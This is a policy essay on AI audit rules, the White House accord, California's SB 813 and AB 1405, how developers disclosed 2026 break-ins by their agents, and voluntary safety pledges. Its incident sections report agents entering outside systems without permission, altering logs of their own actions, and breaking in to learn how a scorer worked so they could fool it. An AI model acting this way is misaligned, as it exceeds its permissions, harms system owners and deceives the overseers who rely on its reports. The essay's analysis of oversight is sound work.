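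The repeat checks would carry over to AI only in part. A technician can return to a chimney within days and expect a similar reading, but two competent evaluators can disagree widely about a model. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. A gap between two evaluators' results would therefore be weak evidence that either was dishonest. Repeat checks would work better on the company's conduct, because a second auditor could use preserved records to confirm whether a monitoring system was switched on in March, who could open the files containing a model's weights and whether staff logged an incident.

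Paying evaluators for accuracy requires knowing the right answer. An agency could arrange this by giving them a model with a known dangerous ability, or company records with planted faults, and paying more to those who find the problem. This would reward only skill at finding the kinds of fault the agency thought of, so it would be a weaker incentive than the one in Gujarat.

AI also lacks a regulator like Gujarat's. The plants cleaned up because honest reports went to an agency that could shut them down, but there may be nobody with comparable power to receive reports like these on frontier models.

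### The text of the White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Five chief executives joined him: Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for that company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The agreement is one page long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it, including the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company promises to put in place:

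1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
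4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The phrase "operating as intended" limits what the auditor can contribute, because the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to read 1% of its agents' actions. If an auditor confirms that it does, the company has met its commitment. The auditor doesn't have to assess whether 1% is enough to catch an agent breaking into another company's servers, unless the company chooses to include that question.

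Each company selects its own auditor, and the accord has no rules on payment or on what the auditor may see. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and nobody is required to share them with the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common auditor or agreed testing method, though they promise to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord sets no penalty for failing to carry out any of the four layers, and it gives nobody the job of declaring that a company has failed.

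Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope, tests those controls and issues a favourable report. Customers might take that report as an endorsement of the whole system. Two developers could both comply with the accord, one with an audit like this and the other with a rigorous one.

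On December 3, administration officials and the companies added some dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
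| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have settled the standards that the auditors are supposed to check them against. An auditor will have little to hold the company to when it signs its contract, and the company can write the standards knowing who will audit it. The dates are still an improvement, because an outsider can easily find out whether a company named an auditor by the new year, but could never have established whether its controls were "robust".

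### What the signatories gained

The accord grants no relief from state law and no protection from lawsuits, so it takes no power away from legislatures or courts. In this respect it's better for the public than Illinois's SB 3444 or the preemption clauses in the federal proposals.

The companies gained politically. Calls to regulate AI were growing after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and the president responded by endorsing what he called corporate "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this with his June order, which had at least set up government scrutiny of new models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also commits the president to the principle that "every company is responsible for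 developing its own technology safely", which lobbyists can quote against almost any bill that would assign that responsibility to anyone else.

The promises required little extra work from companies that already had internal safety teams, as many AI developers did. Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful, since a careless company could have signed it too. The accord may still have changed behaviour at companies that had done less safety work.

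A signatory might also be able to use its audits in court. If a model caused harm, the company could point to a clean report as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, while victims could use a report whose warnings the company had ignored. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage of the accord, because audits would help courts tell negligence from an accident. How much they would help depends on their quality, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to want a narrow audit.

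The Cato Institute also makes the best case that the accord has some force. A company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. The commission might be able to enforce the specific December promises this way, but the accord's original wording would be hard to enforce because the commission would have to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". For a first deception, the commission can usually obtain an order to stop but not a fine. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials leading the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which makes him less independent of the White House than an enforcer should be.

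The Cato Institute praises the accord for leaving developers free to choose an auditor without a government licence. Licensing can keep capable newcomers out and make approved firms complacent. But letting companies choose their auditors was a central feature of the system that produced false readings in Gujarat, and the institute's article proposes no substitute for the checks that made the auditors there more honest.

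Signing the accord carried some legal risk, since the president's signature doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings between competitors to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### Did the accord displace binding rules?

The accord could have displaced a law only if some law was likely before September 29 and less likely afterwards. The federal candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members introduced in July. Its chances depended on a president whose June order had already ruled out mandatory licensing, so the accord probably had little to displace in 2026.

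Later events also suggest that the accord did not prevent further rules. Trahan released her outline for a stronger version of the bill in November, and on November 30 Amodei, who had signed the accord, proposed legislation that goes far beyond the accord. States remained free to make their own rules and continued to do so. Newsom signed a law restricting automated decisions in employment the day after the White House ceremony, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

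The larger risk is in 2027. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean the United States would stick with self-regulation. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from October 4 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due about February 1, a day after the last of the companies' deadlines. The force could report that the companies had met their commitments and that no law was needed. If the president then vetoed a bill and cited the accord, that would be fairly good evidence that the accord had displaced legislation.

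The accord could also weaken a future law if lawmakers used it as a model. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A law that codified these steps exactly would let each developer choose its own auditor and keep the findings to itself. If such a law also overrode state rules, it would replace Illinois's mandatory audits with something much weaker.

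### California's SB 813 began as a liability shield

California's first plan was to reward developers for accepting an outside check. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 813 in February 2025. Its March version would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued for injury or property damage caused by a certified product would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

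This shield was wider than the one in Illinois's SB 3444. It would have covered harm of any size, extended to companies that merely used the AI, and protected even reckless conduct. The committee's staff imagined a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system and sends its cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. As under SB 3444, companies would also have had a reason not to look for faults.

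The certifiers would have competed for the business of the companies they certified, and the committee's staff warned that this could start a race to the bottom. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. The attorney general could have rejected or later revoked an approval but could not have changed a certifier's plan. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the necessary expertise.

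A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because AI changes too quickly for an ordinary agency to write rules for it, while independent experts could keep revising their standards. They also thought the bill would give companies an incentive to meet those standards. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute answered that legislators could require AI companies to submit to regulation, as they do with makers of other dangerous products. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that a company could already argue in court that it had met a good standard. The group also said that injured people should not lose their rights because a private body had set a bad one.

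In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. Courts would have assumed due care until someone produced evidence against it. This would have protected developers much less, because people suing for negligence must prove carelessness anyway, although a victim with no access to company records might still have struggled to rebut the presumption. The bill stalled in committee that May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

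McNerney revived it in January 2026 with a new name for the certifiers, "independent verification organizations", and a new state commission to approve them. The January version also seems to have dropped the presumption, judging by the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). On August 24 McNerney removed the commission and the provisions for the state to write minimum and advanced safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes but still thought it too early for a state framework. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, and Newsom signed it on September 9.

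So the enacted law has neither the legal protection for developers nor the state-written standards for the public. Removing the standards also changed the purpose of an audit. An earlier 2026 version counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit, according to the California Assembly's *SB 813*. The enacted law counts only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

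### What protection remains

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has one sentence that bears on a developer's defence. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court may consider the audit but doesn't have to presume that the company was careful. The victim has no additional burden, and the company can still lose.

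This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do already, so the sentence probably changes little. It mentions that an audit happened but not whether the company passed, so an audit that uncovered a danger the company then ignored would be just as relevant, and would help the victim. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's summary, acknowledges that the meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. It tells companies that an audit may give them "some protection", though the advantage is fairly small.

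Under a separate clause, the law doesn't create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", so a victim can't win just by showing that a company failed to meet one. Developers also don't have to undergo an audit.

### Who approves the verifiers

California's Government Operations Agency will approve the verifiers, but it has to publish its criteria first. The law gave it until January 1, 2028, but an executive order Newsom signed on September 18 moved the deadline to May 1, 2027. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, its independence from the company under assessment and how it handles conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending verifiers for failures such as misleading audit reports, poor cybersecurity and conflicts that compromise independence.

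A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic's federal draft has a similar fee rule. Both rules leave a gap, because the developer still decides who gets the next contract. The market-rate condition isn't much of a safeguard either, since a low market rate can be a sign that the audits are poor. In Gujarat, plants usually paid less for an audit than a thorough one would have cost, because auditors were competing for clients who did not want thorough audits.

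Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding. The 2025 version would also have required certifiers to report on whether existing safeguards were adequate. The enacted law omits this requirement, so legislators might not learn from the annual reports whether verifiers had found anything wrong. The 2025 version would also have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's approval if a product it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted grounds for suspension don't include harm, though the agency could perhaps suspend a verifier in such a case for conduct that calls its competence into question.

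Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, deals with auditors more broadly. SB 813 sets up an optional credential, while AB 1405 makes it illegal from January 1, 2029, to sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the same agency. The registry itself will open during 2027. According to Mondaq's summary, the law:

- bars an audit if the auditor has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity;
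- bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work;
- bars an individual from auditing a subject for which he or she had material responsibility at the company within the past 12 months;
- requires a report to give the audit's scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any faults and whether the company followed its own safety standards;
- requires auditors to keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

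The ban on auditors evaluating their own earlier work covers Desai's example of a firm that audits controls it helped to design. The ten-year rule preserves the evidence that a court or a second auditor would need. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

Bauer-Kahan said that industry can't be left to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two laws improve the quality of outside auditors, but covered audits will be compulsory only where another state law requires them. SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, may be one such law. California still asks frontier developers only whether they used an outside evaluator.

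The voluntary system also means that when a developer publishes no audit result, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the audit or hid a bad result. The registration details that Mondaq lists include the auditor's qualifications and procedures but not its clients. The agency could fix this cheaply by having auditors notify it whenever they begin an audit, and by publishing the notices.

### Choosing, paying and acting on the result

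| | Gujarat trial | White House accord | California's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Lottery | The developer | The developer, from registered auditors |
| Who pays | Central fund, at a fixed fee | Not stated, so presumably the developer | The developer may, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| What the auditor can see | The plant's emissions, by direct measurement | Not stated | Whatever the company agrees to show |
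| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The board committee | The company, with no general duty to publish in either law as summarised |
| Who can stop the activity | The regulator, by closing the plant | The company | Nobody under these laws |

California's law has better rules on conflicts of interest than the White House accord, and it is the only one of the two under which an auditor can lose the right to work. The accord has broader participation, because six companies have promised to hire an auditor and California doesn't require any frontier developer to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits and state officials enforce it, but developers there also hire their own auditors.

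An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on the company it audits. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR needed the access to read the agents' records, and few nonprofits could have afforded it. A public fund for audits would therefore have to cover computing costs as well as salaries, or the developer would still control how much the evaluator could examine.

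None of these arrangements establishes who would act on an alarming report about a model. In his order, Newsom asked the agency to consult national experts and recommend, by November 16, whether to place verifiers inside frontier companies and whether a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models is feasible. He also asked about having verifiers check developers' safety frameworks and about incident reports covering loss of control over a model. These measures would matter more than the registry, but they would probably need new legislation.

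### The interests of people who sell audits

Many of the most informed comments on AI auditing come from firms that would profit from it. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune disclosed above her article. Her criticism of the accord holds up, because anyone can check it against the one-page text. Her commercial interest shows more in the remedies she recommends, which are minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent review of audit quality and, where appropriate, accreditation, which her firm already offers. She doesn't recommend taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, although the Gujarat trial suggests that this may matter most.

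Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said that verification gives companies "a credible way to show their system safeguards work", as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reported. Whether it is credible depends on details that the agency has not written yet. The legislature's own analyses name Fathom as the bill's sponsor, and the enacted law is far less generous to certified companies than the version Fathom first supported. Accountants also benefit from the rules. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants and accounting firms in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements, which gives them an advantage over a small technical laboratory that may know much more about AI.

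The companies that would buy the audits have the opposite bias. BSA, whose members would pay some of the costs, told legislators that other programmes could promote responsible AI without the problems third-party audits create. Neither side gains much from a system in which a public body picks the auditor and sets the fee, so neither is likely to propose one.

The Government Operations Agency could introduce some of it before May 2027. SB 813 expressly lets companies pay their verifiers, so the agency probably can't require a central fund. But it has to write criteria for independence and procedures for suspending verifiers, and those could include a limit on how many years a verifier may serve one developer, or rechecks of a random sample of its work. In Gujarat, the researchers also learned from repeat measurements that the old reports were false.

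## How developers disclosed the break-ins by their own agents in 2026

Until independent auditors start work, the public mostly depends on developers to report their own failures. State laws require incident reports, and so would the federal proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026, developers' AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) repeatedly entered or misused outside systems, usually while the companies were testing the agents.

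| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | Who disclosed it first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | July 24 | Anthropic | July 30 |
| Google's test | May | – | The press, before Google confirmed it | September |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | By June | – | Outside researchers and Reuters | September 4 |
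| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | Australia's prime minister | September 24, Australian time |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Meta's incident | – | – | – | August 5 |

A dash marks a detail left open. Most dates in the OpenAI and Anthropic rows come from the companies or governments involved. The main exception is August 11, the day OpenAI found the Medicare breach. That date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, so calculations that use it could be off by some days.

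### How long the developers took to notice

Hugging Face announced on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but it did not yet know whose system was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research network, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. When they reported these to Hugging Face, they learned it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair.

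OpenAI identified its agents a week after the break-in ended, but it had seen warning signs since May. In its August technical report, OpenAI says that an internal team noticed around May 26 that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, reported the flaw to the system's manufacturer and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

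OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand in early July what the agents' messages meant. At least some of the alarms therefore worked, but the people who received them misjudged them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

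Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents and had no alarm to alert it to them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious one, a model got into a company's database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

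The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for up to about 16 weeks, and finding it took about a day. Anthropic admits that it and the testing firm could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance. Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

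A delay in detecting a break-in is evidence about how well a company can monitor its own systems, one of the capabilities that testing a model cannot reveal. A published safety plan would have looked just as reassuring in June, when OpenAI's staff were explaining away an alert and Anthropic's staff were not reading the transcripts. Outsiders also learn little from a company's silence when they don't know whether it has looked for break-ins.

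Counting reported incidents can be misleading. Suppose two developers each have ten break-ins. One finds three and reports them all, while the other finds nine and reports six. The second looks twice as dangerous, although it monitors its agents far better. It is also less honest about what it finds, and the public can't see either difference.

### How long they took to tell anyone

Both companies disclosed quickly. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. Three days after finding the incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, and it published its account three days after that.

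The Australian government waited much longer. OpenAI told it on September 10, about 30 days after finding the breach and 84 days after the breach happened, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report software flaws. Albanese complained to Altman about both the delay and the mailbox. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't tell the country's cyber intelligence agency until September 15. Albanese told the public on September 24, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), so the government was responsible for the last two weeks of the public's wait.

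The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But the agent had got past a government's access controls, and the government couldn't preserve its own evidence or check for further damage until somebody told it. Even if OpenAI needed time to sort serious cases from harmless ones in a very large review, it did not have to finish before sending a warning.

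The obvious difference between the two cases is that Hugging Face was already investigating, while nobody in Australia had noticed anything. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its role quiet for long. A company that discloses promptly only when outsiders are about to find out provides little information. Two cases can't establish that OpenAI behaves this way, and Anthropic acted differently by approaching organisations that had no suspicions.

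Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported on September 4 that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that its moderators began deleting the pages in June and that one agent told the others where to find a backup.

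The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, and inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial but consistent with that inference. Anyone may edit a wiki, so OpenAI may not have considered the posts a break-in. The day after the report appeared, the company acknowledged the episode and said that such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It also admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models.

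A delay in reporting is evidence about a company's priorities and procedures. Outsiders can act on it more easily than on a delay in detection, because they only need to know when the company found out and when it told somebody. But they usually have to rely on the company for the first date.

### What the reporting laws required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours after discovery but takes effect only in January 2027, so no developer could have breached it in 2026. The next table shows what the deadlines would have been if both laws had covered these cases.

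| Incident | Developer found out | 72 hours | 15 days | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 |
| Anthropic's three incidents | July 24 | July 27 | August 8 | The organisations it could reach on July 27, the public on July 30 |
| Medicare portal | August 11 | August 14 | August 26 | Services Australia on September 10 |

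In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed both deadlines by two weeks or more. Anthropic was well within California's limit, but it would have had to tell New York officials on the same day it told the victims.

The law probably didn't cover most of these cases, though. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law uses the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft, 50 people and $1 billion. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

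Only the Hugging Face incident could plausibly meet this last definition. Agents got around OpenAI's controls, and some altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, but the outside investigators found that the instructions allowed agents to use only one specified weakness in each target, so attacking OpenAI's systems was not part of the test. It is harder to judge whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either side, though OpenAI itself called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

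The Medicare agent got past the Australian government's controls, not those of the agent's developer, and nobody was hurt. Anthropic's models mostly believed, wrongly, that they were still in a simulation, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had tried to escape. Neither case seems to meet the definition. The definition that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It included a model acting without a user's request if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the New York act close to California's version.

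Even under a wider definition, the start of the reporting period would be open to dispute. If OpenAI "discovered" an incident on June 27, when responders linked the alert to its agents, a 15-day limit would have expired on July 12, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour limit would have expired on June 30, a week before OpenAI resumed the tests. A report then might have led an official to ask what had changed before the tests restarted.

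California also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one about Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would similarly exempt assessment reports.

### What the companies disclosed beyond the law

California asks for little in an incident report beyond the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's report discloses the alert of June 27 and the decision to let the test continue. A company hiding its mistakes would have left out these details, so this part of the account deserves considerable trust. OpenAI also disclosed that a configuration error at outside evaluators' test sites had let its models reach the internet.

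Anthropic named the models involved and described one that carried on after recognising that its target was real. The company promised to publish a transcript and was talking to METR about an outside review. Going only by the definitions above, the law did not require Anthropic to tell the public anything.

METR and Redwood's investigation went further than a company's own report can. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at OpenAI's offices, during which they interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and a dump of the agents' messages. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found that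 the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. The investigators later concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The correction matters because copying answers and deceiving the scorer call for different remedies. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack.

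But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had added. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although the investigators say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also made unavailable to its own researchers.

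The three investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because there was too much material for them to read themselves. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing.

The most important exclusion for judging self-reporting was OpenAI's own investigation and response. As a result, nobody outside the company has independently established what its staff knew and when. The dates of the May, June and July warnings all come from OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) raised a related complaint in a September 9 letter to Altman, citing reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

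The technical report also came out on August 26, about fifteen days after OpenAI found the Medicare breach and fifteen days before it told Australia, which shows that a company can be very open about one incident while silent about another.

### What self-reporting can replace

Developers' reports can replace much of the technical investigation after an incident. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and could trace the attack back through its own network. An agency with a small staff would have needed months to reconstruct this, if it could do so at all. Reports also help other companies. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had published its report, and without that search Anthropic's victims would probably still not know about the break-ins.

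Self-reporting can't replace a duty to look for incidents. If the reporting deadline starts at discovery, a company benefits from discovering incidents late, and a heavy penalty for each reported incident strengthens that incentive. American aviation partly addresses this by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own mistakes through a NASA programme. An AI law could likewise reduce penalties for incidents that a developer reports promptly and raise them for incidents that an outsider finds first. It could also require companies to search their agents' records on a fixed schedule and have an independent evaluator recheck a random sample. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. In a recent report, METR counted dozens more incidents across the major developers.

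Victims can't be relied on to detect these break-ins themselves. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. The German moderators saw the posts but couldn't tell whose they were. Legislators can require a developer that learns its agent has entered a system without permission to warn the system's owner within a few days, whether or not anyone was hurt. The warning can be one paragraph long, with the analysis to follow.

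The Medicare case is also a reason to avoid contingent terms that rely on the developer to report its own failure. OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before any government did, even though it had no legal relief to lose by reporting it.

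## Voluntary pledges and evaluators placed inside the company

After the episode on the German wiki, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Developers have made many such promises since 2023. Most are not backed by statute, and a company can usually rewrite its own. To decide how far to rely on a promise, outsiders need to know what consequences the company would face for dropping it and whether anyone would notice.

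### The record since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Nine more companies had joined by mid-2024. The companies presented the commitments as temporary, intending to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

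In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly shown they were doing to meet the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

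A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company with no security. Developers have good reason to say little about their security measures. The commitment asked for something outsiders could not observe and did not require companies to show that they had done it. Wang and her co-authors recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

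Many developers have since written safety frameworks, which are more specific because they name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one calls for. By February 2025, METR could list policies from at least eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was one of the earliest and contained an unusually strong promise.

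### What Anthropic's pause pledge said, and what replaced it

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety rules for American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes the levels for biological weapons. A level 2 model may give instructions for making such a weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search would. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. Anthropic pledged not to release models above a given level until it had strong enough safeguards, and to pause the training of more powerful ones if its safety work fell behind. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) reported that Amodei hoped the pledge would push competitors to make similar ones and eventually lead to binding regulation.

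The policy did affect at least one release. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were about to launch their own models. He ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful, but a week's delay is weak evidence that the company would have accepted a six-month pause.

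Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In place of the old pledge, the company promised Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe its planned safety work, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

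There is a serious argument that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and the public may be no safer. But Anthropic's rivals were not bound in 2023 either. Anthropic had bet that they would follow, and they copied the format of its policy without accepting an obligation that would hold everyone back together. Critics concluded that voluntary pauses were finished, and Transformer's headline said almost exactly that. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

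### Why the pledge did not tie the company's hands

In Fearon's terms, a leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer if he backs down. Suppose a developer would lose 100 by pausing, 40 in trust by openly breaking its pledge, and only 10 by first revising the pledge and publishing its reasons. It will then pause only when it would lose less than 10 by doing so. It would accept a short delay but rewrite the policy to avoid a long one, which is the case the pledge was meant for. If a statute imposed a fine of 150 for continuing, the developer could not avoid the fine by editing its own policy, so it would pause.

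California's SB 53 offers limited protection against broken pledges. A large developer that violates its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its California compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise that appears only in the policy doesn't get this protection.

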